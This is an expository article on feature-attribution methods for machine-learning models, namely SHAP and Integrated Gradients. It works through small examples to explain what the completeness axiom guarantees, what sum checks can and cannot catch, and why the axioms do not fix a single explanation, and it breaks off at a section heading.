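# Additivity and completeness of SHAP and Integrated Gradients: what these axioms guarantee about explanations and what they do not

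## What are SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and what do they add up to?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and Integrated Gradients are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each takes a model, one input and a reference to compare it with, and assigns each feature a positive or negative share of the prediction. The shares sum to the prediction minus the reference value. Two papers from 2017 introduced the methods, but the mathematics is decades older and comes from economists who wanted to split profits and costs fairly.

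### Models, attributions and baselines

For both methods, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and returns a number $f(x)$. The features might be a person's age and income, the brightness of each pixel in a picture, or the numbers that encode a word. If a model returns several numbers, such as one score for each label an image could have, each explanation covers one score. SHAP only requires running the model on chosen inputs. Integrated Gradients also requires the model's slopes, so it suits neural networks and does not work on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

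An attribution is the number that an explanation method gives to one feature for one prediction. Suppose a linear model predicts a flat's monthly rent as 200 euros, plus 10 for each square metre, minus 50 for each kilometre from the centre. For a flat of 60 square metres, 2 kilometres out, it predicts 700 euros. Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value would attribute 600 to size and −100 to distance. But *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that this implicitly compares each feature's value with zero, and no flat has zero square metres. A more sensible comparison might be a flat of 50 square metres, 3 kilometres out, for which the model predicts 550 euros. Size then gets +100 and distance +50, which sum to 150, the difference between the two predictions.

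The baseline is the reference input with which the method compares the input being explained. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, suggests a black image as the baseline for images and an all-zero embedding for text. SHAP users more often supply a background distribution, which is a set of baselines over which the method averages. The SHAP package's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen rows of data for this set.

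In the rent model, an extra square metre adds 10 euros wherever the flat is, so its contribution is clear. In most models, the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, $f(a,b) = a \cdot b$ gives a firm's spending when it buys $a$ units at a price of $b$ each. Last quarter the firm bought 1 unit at a price of 1, and this quarter it bought 2 units at a price of 3, so its spending rose from 1 to 6. Of that increase of 5, the extra unit at the old price accounts for 1, and the price rise on the old unit accounts for 2. The other 2 arose only because both quantity and price changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are essentially rules for dividing up such joint effects.

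### The Shapley value, and SHAP as an application of it

SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups of players share what they earn together. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up on a given day. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ employees and $v(S)$ for the profit when exactly the group $S$ comes to work. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the extra profit when that employee joins it. Since the contribution depends on who is already there, the Shapley value averages it over all groups that the employee could join:

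$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose the employees arrive one at a time in a random order, with all $d!$ orders equally likely. The fraction is the probability that the employees who arrive before employee $i$ are exactly the group $S$. With three employees, $i$ arrives first with probability 1/3, after only one particular colleague with probability 1/6, and after both colleagues with probability 1/3. The Shapley value of employee $i$ is therefore the average change in profit when $i$ arrives.

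Applying the formula to a prediction requires a value function $v(S)$, which defines what counts as the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The known features keep their values from the explained input. The unknown ones still need values, because most models cannot run with missing inputs. With a single baseline, the unknown features take their baseline values. With a background distribution, there are two common choices. The marginal value function fills in the unknown features from the background data without regard to the known ones, and averages the resulting outputs. The conditional value function fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined it with the conditional version, then assumed independent features to make the computation feasible,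 which turns it into the marginal version.

In the spending example, the input is $(2,3)$ and the baseline is $(1,1)$. Computing the value function takes four runs of the model, which give 1 with neither feature switched on, $f(2,1) = 2$ with only $a$ on, $f(1,3) = 3$ with only $b$ on, and 6 with both on. The two features can be switched on in two orders.

| Order | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
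| $a$, then $b$ | 2 − 1 = 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| $b$, then $a$ | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

The attributions are 2 and 3, which sum to 5 = 6 − 1. Each order credits the joint effect of 2 to the feature that comes last, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of it.

With several background rows, the marginal version of SHAP computes the same sum against each row and averages the results, as Chen and colleagues note. If we add a second background row, $(1,3)$, which differs from the input only in $a$, then for that row $a$ gets the whole change from 3 to 6 and $b$ gets 0. Averaging this with the previous result gives 2.5 for $a$ and 1.5 for $b$. Their total is 4, which equals the model's output of 6 on the input minus its average output of 2 on the two background rows.

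The number of groups doubles with every feature, so computing SHAP values exactly for 20 features takes about a million values of $v$. SHAP software therefore usually samples some of the groups or uses the structure of the model. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues present a fast exact algorithm for models built from decision trees in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*.

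### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of a model at a given input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If $a \cdot b$ is the total cost of $a$ units at price $b$, the slope in $a$ is $b$, since one more unit adds $b$ to the cost, and the slope in $b$ is $a$.

Multiplying each feature's change by its slope at the explained input generally doesn't give shares that add up to the change in output. In the spending example, $a$ gets 1 × 3 = 3 and $b$ gets 2 × 2 = 4, for a total of 7, while the real change is 5. Using the slopes at the baseline instead gives 1 + 2 = 3, which is too low. The error can be larger. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives an example in which a purchasing cost is the product of an amount, a price and an exchange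 rate. The cost rises by 86, but using the slopes at the final values gives a total of 130.5.

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by using the slopes all the way along. Draw a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, so that every feature covers the same fraction of its own distance at the same time. Walk along it in tiny steps, and at each step credit every feature with its slope at that point times the small distance it has just moved. As a formula, with $\alpha$ running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input:

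$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A feature's attribution is its total change multiplied by the function's average slope in that feature along the line. In the spending example, the line runs through the points $(1+\alpha,\ 1+2\alpha)$. The slope in $a$ is $1+2\alpha$, which averages 2, and $a$ changes by 1, so its attribution is 2. The slope in $b$ is $1+\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and $b$ changes by 2, so its attribution is 3. The attributions again sum to 5.

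On a real network, software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in output and to add points if they differ too much. With 20 points, their version of the average gives attributions of 2.05 and 3.05 in the spending example, a total of 5.1.

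SHAP and Integrated Gradients reach the same answer here by different routes. On a rectangle with the baseline $(1,1)$ at one corner and the input $(2,3)$ at the opposite one, the Shapley calculation follows the edges, changing one feature completely before the next, and averages over the possible paths. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods always agree when the function is a sum of products, none of which repeats a variable, plus any functions of single variables. Outside this class they do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, which is the smaller number all along the diagonal, while the Shapley calculation attributes one half to each feature. In both cases the attributions sum to the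 total change of 1.

### What the attributions add up to

The property that these examples share is completeness: the attributions sum to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. For Integrated Gradients,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

For SHAP with a single baseline the right-hand side is the same. With a background distribution, the average output over the background takes the place of $f(x')$:

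$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $X$ is a row drawn at random from the background. Lundberg and Lee call this average the base value, the prediction one would make without knowing any of the features. The marginal and the conditional value function share it, because with no known features there is nothing to condition on. They can therefore divide the total quite differently among the features and still arrive at the same total. Integrated Gradients can use a background distribution too. One runs it from each background row and averages, and the attributions then sum to the same difference as SHAP's.

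The equation holds for whichever output $f$ represents. For a yes-or-no classifier built with the XGBoost library, the SHAP package by default explains the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of yes and the probability of no. The attributions and the base value then sum to the log-odds, not the probability people might expect.

Moving the base value to the other side gives an additive explanation, in which the prediction equals a reference value plus one number per feature. Most users see these methods in this form. For the firm's spending, this is 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.

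### Where the methods and their names came from

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 and proved that it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967), a talk to management scientists, describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth when the players line up at random, and names the conditions symmetry, efficiency and additivity. The talk also gives a formula for games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. This formula is an integral along a diagonal, and *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) sets out the theory behind it.

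According to *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), a survey of the field, that formula was first applied in 1978 to set telephone billing rates at Cornell University that shared the cost of the service among its users. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, explain it as a process in which all the goods are produced together in fixed proportions, starting from nothing, and each good is charged its current marginal cost at every moment. Integrated Gradients is the same process with features in place of goods and a baseline in place of nothing, as Sundararajan and colleagues say themselves. Sundararajan's 2011 paper with Sun had already taken most of this step by extending the method from sharing a cost to sharing out the change in any function between two points, with applications to advertising and investment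 portfolios.

Shapley-based explanations were also in use before 2017. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) credit Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko with earlier explanations of single predictions, in which the features' contributions sum to the difference between the prediction and an expected output. Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP and new ways to estimate the values, and they observed that six existing methods all produced additive explanations of the same form.

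Completeness has different names in different fields. Game theorists call it efficiency, because the players divide everything they have earned. Writers on cost sharing call it budget balance. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy and add the base value to the attributions instead of subtracting it from the model's output, which is equivalent.

"Additivity" has two meanings. In Shapley's list, it means that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two. Sundararajan and colleagues require the same of weighted sums of models and call the condition linearity, which is a less ambiguous name. For instance, suppose every unit also costs 5 to ship, which adds $5a$ to the spending model. Going from $(1,1)$ to $(2,3)$, the shipping model alone gives attributions of 5 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. In the combined model, $a$ therefore gets 2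 + 5 = 7 and $b$ gets 3 + 0 = 3.

In the SHAP literature, "additivity" often means completeness. Lundberg and colleagues write that local accuracy is "known as additivity in game theory", which is not how Shapley used the word. The SHAP package's `check_additivity` option tests whether the attributions and the base value sum to the model's output, so passing it is evidence of completeness for the predictions tested. Linearity, a separate property, lets software explain a random forest by explaining each decision tree separately and averaging the attributions, because the forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs.

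## Why does the sum always come out right?

Completeness holds for the same reason that twelve monthly changes in a bank balance add up to the change over the year. Each month starts with the previous month's closing balance, so the balances in between cancel out. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both go from the baseline to the explained input in consecutive steps and credit the change in output at each step to the features that changed.

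### Switching on one feature at a time

Take any order of the $d$ features and let $S_k$ be the set of the first $k$ features in that order. $S_0$ is then the empty set and $S_d$ is the set $N$ of all features. The feature in place $k$ gets $v(S_k) - v(S_{k-1})$, its marginal contribution to the features before it. These contributions add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \bigl[v(S_k) - v(S_{k-1})\bigr] = v(N) - v(\emptyset),$$

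because every value except the first and the last occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With three features in the order $a, b, c$, the sum is $[v(a) - v(\emptyset)] + [v(ab) - v(a)] + [v(abc) - v(ab)]$, and only $v(abc) - v(\emptyset)$ survives. Mathematicians call this telescoping.

A feature's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all $d!$ orders. The features' contributions add up to the same total, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, in every order, so their Shapley values add up to it too. In SHAP, $v(N)$ is the model's output $f(x)$ and $v(\emptyset)$ is the base value, so the SHAP values sum to $f(x)$ minus the base value, which is the completeness equation.

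The proof uses only the values of $v$ with every feature off and with every feature on. Suppose a bug in the spending example makes $v$ equal 100 instead of 2 when only $a$ is on, and −50 instead of 3 when only $b$ is on. If $a$ is turned on first, the shares are 99 for $a$ and −94 for $b$. If $b$ is turned on first, they are 56 for $a$ and −51 for $b$. The averages, 77.5 for $a$ and −72.5 for $b$, are nonsense, but they still sum to the correct total of 5.

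The proof does need the averaging over orders. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that Sarpong and Commey also list, gives every group of other features equal weight. Take $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with baseline $(0,0,0)$ and input $(1,1,1)$. Turning on a feature raises the output by 1 if the other two are already on and by 0 otherwise. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so the Shapley values are 1/3 each and sum to 1. Only one of the four possible groups of other features contains both of them, so each Banzhaf value is 1/4. These sum to 3/4, although the output rose by 1.

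### Moving all features together

For Integrated Gradients, let $g(\alpha) = f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)$ be the model's output after a fraction $\alpha$ of the straight line from baseline to input. Since $g$ depends on a single number, its total change is the integral of its slope. By the chain rule, that slope is a sum with one term per feature: the model's slope in the feature, times the speed at which the feature moves. On the straight line, feature $i$ moves at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, so

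$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x_i')\, d\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

The last step swaps the sum and the integral. In the spending example, the two terms integrate to the 2 and 3 found earlier.

The sum also comes out right along a curve or a route with corners, where the features change at varying rates, because the chain rule still splits every small change in output among them. Sundararajan and colleagues call a method a path method if it adds up gradients along a chosen path from the baseline to the input, and they point out that all path methods satisfy completeness. This holds even if the path leaves the region between the two points. Suppose the firm's price first rises from 1 to 10 while it buys one unit, then the firm adds the second unit, and then the price falls to 3. The price gets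 +9 for the rise and −14 for the fall, a total of −5, and the second unit gets +10, so the sum is still 5.

With a single baseline, each order of adding features in the Shapley calculation also follows a path from the baseline to the input, along the edges of the box between them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) calls SHAP's average over these paths an ensemble of path methods.

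The gradient proof fails for models whose output jumps. If the output is 0 up to $x = 0.5$ and 1 beyond it, the slope is 0 wherever it exists, so Integrated Gradients attributes nothing to $x$ even though the output rises by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require a continuous function that has a slope almost everywhere. Networks built from the usual components meet this condition, including those that use the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

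Even for a continuous network, the integral can be undefined if the path runs exactly along a crease. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The two features are equal along the whole path, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere on it. In practice, software picks some number for the slope. They note that $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$. If the software uses $s$ as the slope of the ReLU at its corner, $x_1$ gets $s$ and $x_2$ gets $1 - s$. A programmer's convention therefore determines the whole split, but the total is 1 for every $s$, so checking the sum cannot detect this.

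Both proofs also need a baseline as a starting point. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that completeness without a baseline, which would require the attributions to sum to $f(x)$ itself, leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model outputs 5 for every input, none of its features has any effect, yet their attributions would have to sum to 5.

### One equation for $d$ numbers

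Any feature order, path or value function with the same start and end values gives the same total, so we cannot use the total to decide which of them is right. Completeness is one equation in $d$ unknowns, so we can choose $d - 1$ of the attributions freely and set the last one to make the sum correct. For a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, 9,999 of the 10,000 attributions remain free.

For the firm's spending, all of the following satisfy completeness.

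| Rule | Share of $a$ (units) | Share of $b$ (price) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on $a$, then $b$ | 1 | 4 |
| Switch on $b$, then $a$ | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients | 2 | 3 |
| Path that takes the price to 10 and back to 3 | 10 | −5 |
| Shapley value with the bug in $v$ | 77.5 | −72.5 |
| Everything to the first feature | 5 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The last two rules satisfy completeness for every model and every input. They use only the model's outputs at the baseline and at the explained input, so they would give the same answer for any other model with the same two outputs. An explanation can therefore satisfy completeness without containing any information about which features the model uses.

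*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh et al., 2019) also implies that completeness alone does not determine an explanation. The paper uses an explanation to predict how much the output will change when the input changes, and defines infidelity as the average squared error of these predictions over all the changes of interest. If the only change of interest is the one from the input to a fixed baseline, an explanation has the lowest possible infidelity exactly when it satisfies completeness. This gives only one equation, and the formula for the best explanation fails when there is more than one feature because it requires inverting a matrix of rank one. With many changes of interest, the best explanation can be unique. If the changes reset random subsets of features to a zero baseline, with suitable weights, it is the Shapley value.

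*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) generalises completeness to subsets of features. Under its property sensitivity-$n$, the attributions of any $n$ features should sum to the change in output when exactly those features return to the baseline. In the spending example, returning only $a$ to its baseline lowers the output from 6 to 3, so $a$ should get 3. Returning only $b$ lowers it to 2, so $b$ should get 4. Returning both lowers it by 5, but 3 + 4 = 7. No pair of attributions meets all three conditions, because returning either feature to its baseline also removes their joint effect of 2, which is then counted twice. Completeness for every subset is therefore impossible when features interact like this. Completeness for the full set alone leaves the division of the total almost entirely open,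 so methods need further axioms to determine it.

### What a sum check catches

Software usually approximates the attributions, and comparing their sum with the change in output is a quick test of the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2, and the exact attribution is $1/2 \times 2 = 1$.

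Suppose we approximate the integral with three steps, using the slope at the left end of each. The slopes at 0, 2/3 and 4/3 are 1, 1 and 0, which average 2/3 and give an attribution of 1.33. The formula in the 2017 paper uses the right end of each step instead, which gives 0.67. In both cases, the sum check detects an error of a third. The error shrinks with more steps. With left ends and any odd number $m$ of steps, the result is $1 + 1/m$, so 21 steps give 1.05 and 301 steps give 1.003.

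The paper's rule of thumb of 20 to 300 steps works well for this small example, but a highly nonlinear network can need more. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system for this reason. It is therefore better to check the sum each time than to rely on a fixed number of steps.

A sum check can also reveal that a method does not suit the model. DeepLIFT is a faster relative of Integrated Gradients that replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with its average slope between the baseline and the input. It was designed to satisfy completeness, but Ancona and colleagues show that it fails to do so when a network multiplies signals together, as some recurrent networks do. In their example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the output rises from 0 to 4 between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(3,2)$. The first ReLU goes from 0 to 2 while $x_1$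 rises by 3, so its average slope is 2/3, and that of the second is 1. DeepLIFT multiplies each input's change by its average slope and by the other ReLU's output, which gives 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 for $x_1$ and 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for $x_2$. These sum to 8, twice the real change. Integrated Gradients gives 2.67 and 1.33, which sum to 4.

The sum can also come out wrong because of a plain mistake. The SHAP documentation says the package's built-in test is there to "catch potential unforeseen errors", and that it currently runs only when the explained output is the model's raw score (the margin). It also warns that the attributions and predictions must be for the same rows in the same order, which is easy to get wrong after shuffling a table. Some ways of estimating the conditional value function add another source of error. One approach, described by Chen and colleagues, is to train a second model to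 approximate the first when features are missing. Telescoping then guarantees that the attributions sum to the second model's outputs, and comparing these with the original model's prediction shows the second model's error at that input.

### What it misses

Errors that cancel between features do not change the sum. Suppose the model is $h(x_1) - h(x_2)$, where $h(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,2)$. The exact Integrated Gradients attributions are 1 and −1. Approximating the integral with three left-end steps gives 1.33 and −1.33. Both are wrong by a third, but they sum to 0, which is the exact change in output, so the completeness check passes. It would also pass with a single step, which gives 2 and −2.

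Some estimators give the right sum by construction. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, samples subsets of features, computes $v$ for each, and fits an additive explanation to the results by weighted regression. The weights are infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match $v$ exactly on both. In practice, the software uses these two constraints to eliminate two unknowns before it fits the rest. Covert and Lee (2020) note in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the values of $v$ on the empty and full sets are enough to satisfy the constraints, regardless of the other subsets.

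In the spending example, suppose the sample contains only the subset $\{a\}$. Its value of 2 is 1 above the value of the empty set, so the fit gives 1 to $a$, and the constraint forces the remaining 4 onto $b$. If the sample contains only $\{b\}$, $a$ gets 3 and $b$ gets 2. With both subsets, the regression gives the correct values, 2 for $a$ and 3 for $b$. The attributions sum to 5 in all three cases.

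Covert and Lee measured this kind of error on a real prediction from a model of census incomes. They ran Kernel SHAP 250 times and compared the results with values from a run long enough to converge. Almost all of the error was variance, meaning that the attributions varied around the right answer from run to run, and very little was systematic bias. Every run would pass a sum check, which does not show how much the individual attributions would change if one sampled again. The original method gave no estimate of that change. Covert and Lee provide one, along with a way to detect when the values have converged. They also recommend sampling each subset together with its complement, which makes the estimates converge faster. In the spending example, that means always sampling $\{a\}$ with $\{b\}$, which gives the exact answer immediately.

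Among the sampling estimators that Chen and colleagues compare, only one other guarantees the sum. It draws whole random orders of the features, and the contributions in each order telescope to the right total, so even a single order passes the check. The rest generally produce a gap, and a common remedy is to spread it evenly over the features. Suppose an estimator returns 1 for $a$ and 3 for $b$ in the spending example, for a total of 4. Spreading the missing 1 gives 1.5 and 3.5. This brings the pair closer to the true values of 2 and 3 overall, as Chen and colleagues say it always does, but it moves $b$ away from its correct value. It also removes the gap, which was a clue to the quality of the estimate. Sarpong and Commey, in their list of evaluation metrics, call the completeness check "trivial" for methods that satisfy it as an axiom. That is fair for Kernel SHAP but too harsh for Integrated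 Gradients, because its numerical approximation may not satisfy completeness even though the exact method does.

### The sum holds on the scale explained

Attributions that sum to a model's output on one scale generally do not sum to it on another. Suppose a classifier works in log-odds, the base value is −2, and three features contribute +1 each, so the prediction is a log-odds of 1. The formula $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts a log-odds $z$ into a probability. As the features are added one at a time, the log-odds rises from −2 to −1, 0 and 1, and the probability rises from about 0.12 to 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73.

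| Features added | Log-odds | Probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0.12 | |
| one | −1 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| two | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| three | 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

In log-odds, the three features contribute equally. In probability, whichever feature comes first gets 0.15 and the other two get 0.23 each, so the split depends on the order. Averaging over the orders gives each feature about 0.20, and the three shares sum to the total rise of 0.61. Converting each attribution to a probability separately does not work, because a log-odds of +1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73, and three times 0.73 is more than 2. The SHAP documentation tells users to add up the base value and the attributions first, then convert the sum.

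With a background distribution, the starting point also changes when the explanation switches from log-odds to probabilities. Two background rows with log-odds of −4 and 0 have an average of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. Their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. An explanation in probabilities therefore starts from 0.26, and its attributions for the same prediction of 0.73 sum to 0.47 instead of 0.61.

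The SHAP package can explain the probability directly, though for tree models only with the marginal value function. The attributions then sum to the probability minus its average over the background, and they can rank the features differently than log-odds attributions do. For example, suppose a model's log-odds are $a + b$, the input has $a = b = 0$, and the background has three rows, one with $a = -10$ and $b = 0$ and two with $a = 0$ and $b = -3$. Each row differs from the input in only one feature, so the order in which features are added doesn't matter. In log-odds, $a$ gets 10/3 = 3.33 and $b$ gets 6/3 = 2. In probability, $a$ gets 0.17 and $b$ gets 0.30. Raising the log-odds from −10 to 0 raises the probability by 0.50, and raising them from −3 to 0 raises it by 0.45. The two features therefore make almost the same difference in probability per row, but $b$ differs from the input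 in twice as many rows.

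## Do the axioms single out one correct explanation?

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so all but one of them can take any value. Three more axioms determine the rest, which is the usual argument for the Shapley value. But the proof assumes that a value function has already been chosen, and the axioms do not help with that choice. Integrated Gradients also has uniqueness theorems, but the earliest ones were false as stated.

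### Four axioms, one formula

*The Explanation Game* (2019) states the axioms in terms of the value function $v$. Under dummy, a feature gets zero attribution if adding it to any set of known features leaves $v$ unchanged. Under symmetry, two features get equal attributions if, for every set of the other features, adding either one changes $v$ by the same amount. Under linearity, the attributions for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of each function's attributions, just as for weighted sums of models.

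We can see why these axioms and completeness leave only one rule by splitting $v$ into pieces. Each piece belongs to a group of features and is added only when every feature in the group is known. In the spending example, $v$ is 1 with nothing known, 2 with $a$, 3 with $b$ and 6 with both. Its pieces are therefore a constant 1, 1 for $a$, 2 for $b$, and 6 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 2 for the pair.

No feature changes the constant, so by the dummy axiom every feature gets 0 from it. In the piece for $a$, $b$ is a dummy and gets 0, so by completeness $a$ gets the whole 1. Likewise, $b$ gets the whole 2 from its own piece. In the piece for the pair, the two features are interchangeable, so by symmetry and completeness each gets 1. Linearity lets us add these results, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 for $a$ and 2 + 1 = 3 for $b$.

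Every value function splits into such pieces in exactly one way. If $m(T)$ is the size of the piece for the group $T$, which game theorists call its Harsanyi dividend, the argument gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \,:\, i \in T} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

Each step follows from the axioms, so at most one rule can satisfy all four. The Shapley value satisfies them, so it must equal this sum.

The proof needs all four axioms. Without completeness, the Banzhaf value also qualifies. Without dummy, one could give equal shares to all features, including any that the model ignores. Without linearity, one could give equal shares to all features except the dummies. This last rule gives 2.5 to each feature in the spending example and 5 to $a$ for a shipping cost of $5a$. For spending and shipping together, it gives 5 each, whereas linearity requires 7.5 and 2.5.

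Without symmetry, one could always add the features in the same order. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes dropping symmetry and giving some orders more weight than others, to reflect what the user knows about causes.

### The axiom that Lundberg and Lee left out

Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with different axioms. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the explained input get zero attribution. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every group of features is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its attribution must be at least as large too. They relied on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, which derives the Shapley value from completeness, symmetry and a condition like consistency, without linearity. They claimed that symmetry was redundant.

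*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) showed that the axioms do not single out one correct explanation. For example, if the model is $x_1 x_2 x_3$, all three features may equal 1 in the explained input and almost always 0 in the background. A method that always adds the features in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and gives each its marginal contribution then produces attributions of about 0, 0 and 1, because the output stays near 0 until the method adds the last feature.

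This rule satisfies all three properties. The contributions telescope, so they sum to the right total. An absent feature changes nothing and gets zero. Each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so it rises if all of that feature's marginal contributions rise. The Shapley value instead gives 1/3 to each feature, so the three properties allow at least two different explanations.

Van Batenburg (2025) reached the same conclusion in a bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, and proved that the theorem holds when symmetry is restored as an axiom. The omission matters little for SHAP, which satisfies symmetry. But the original theorem appears without a full proof in a paper that, according to van Batenburg, has more than 29,000 citations.

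### The axioms take the value function as given

Lundberg and Lee state their theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", which in practice means for a given way of filling in the unknown features. The theorem therefore allows as many SHAP explanations as there are value functions. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) uses the example model $x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Here, $\rho = 0.5$ and the input is $(2,1)$.

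If only $x_1 = 2$ is known, the conditional value function uses the average of $x_2$ given $x_1 = 2$, which is 1, and gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The marginal value function does not account for the correlation. It uses the overall average of $x_2$, which is 0, and gives 2.

| Known features | Conditional $v$ | Marginal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 5 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| both | 5 | 5 |
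| **Shapley value of $x_1$** | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| **Shapley value of $x_2$** | 0.75 | 1.75 |

Both explanations sum to 4.5 and satisfy all four axioms, but $x_1$ gets five times as much attribution as $x_2$ in one and about one and a half times as much in the other.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out the underlying problem, which is that the axioms hold for the value function $v$, but people naturally read them as guarantees about the model $f$. An axiom can hold for $v$ without holding for $f$. For instance, under the conditional value function, a feature that the model never uses can get a non-zero attribution.

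Symmetry can fail in this sense too. Suppose the model is $x + y$, and both features are always 1 or 2. In the background data, $x$ is 2 in 90% of rows and $y$ is 2 in 10%, independently of each other. For the input $(2,2)$, $x$ gets 0.1 and $y$ gets 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation. The result seems reasonable, though, because 2 is unusual for $y$ and ordinary for $x$.

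They also report that linearity fails under the conditional value function, but their example changes the list of features between models. They explain $x$ and $y^2$ as models with one feature each, then compare the results with an explanation of $x + y^2$ as a model with two features. If all three models have the same two features, the conditional value function of the sum is the sum of the other two, and linearity holds.

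Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that "efficiency is all you need" (efficiency is their word for completeness). They call the choice of value function $v$ the most significant decision, because a sharing rule condenses the $2^d$ values of $v$ into $d$ numbers and cannot make up for a badly chosen $v$. Completeness is the one axiom they would insist on, because it ties the attributions to the quantity the user wants to explain. They suspect it also accounts for most of SHAP's appeal.

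They are right about the value function. Their claim about completeness is too strong if taken literally, since equal shares also satisfy completeness. Their actual recommendation is narrower. They describe two families of rules. One averages marginal contributions over the orders with any chosen weights, and the other divides each group's piece among its members in any chosen proportions. Both families always give a dummy feature zero, and in the spending example both allow any share from 1 to 3 for $a$. The Shapley value of 2 is the midpoint, and the only reason to choose it is symmetry, an axiom Lundberg and Lee thought they could omit.

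One could also put axioms on the value function. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) does this, treating the probability density of the data, $p$, as a second input next to the model. The extra axioms narrow the choice of value function, but under their version of completeness the attributions sum to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$ instead of the difference in output, $f(x) - f(x')$. Suppose the output is 5 at an input with density 0.2 and 1 at a baseline with density 0.1. The attributions then sum to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, although the outputs differ by 4.

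### Why the straight line?

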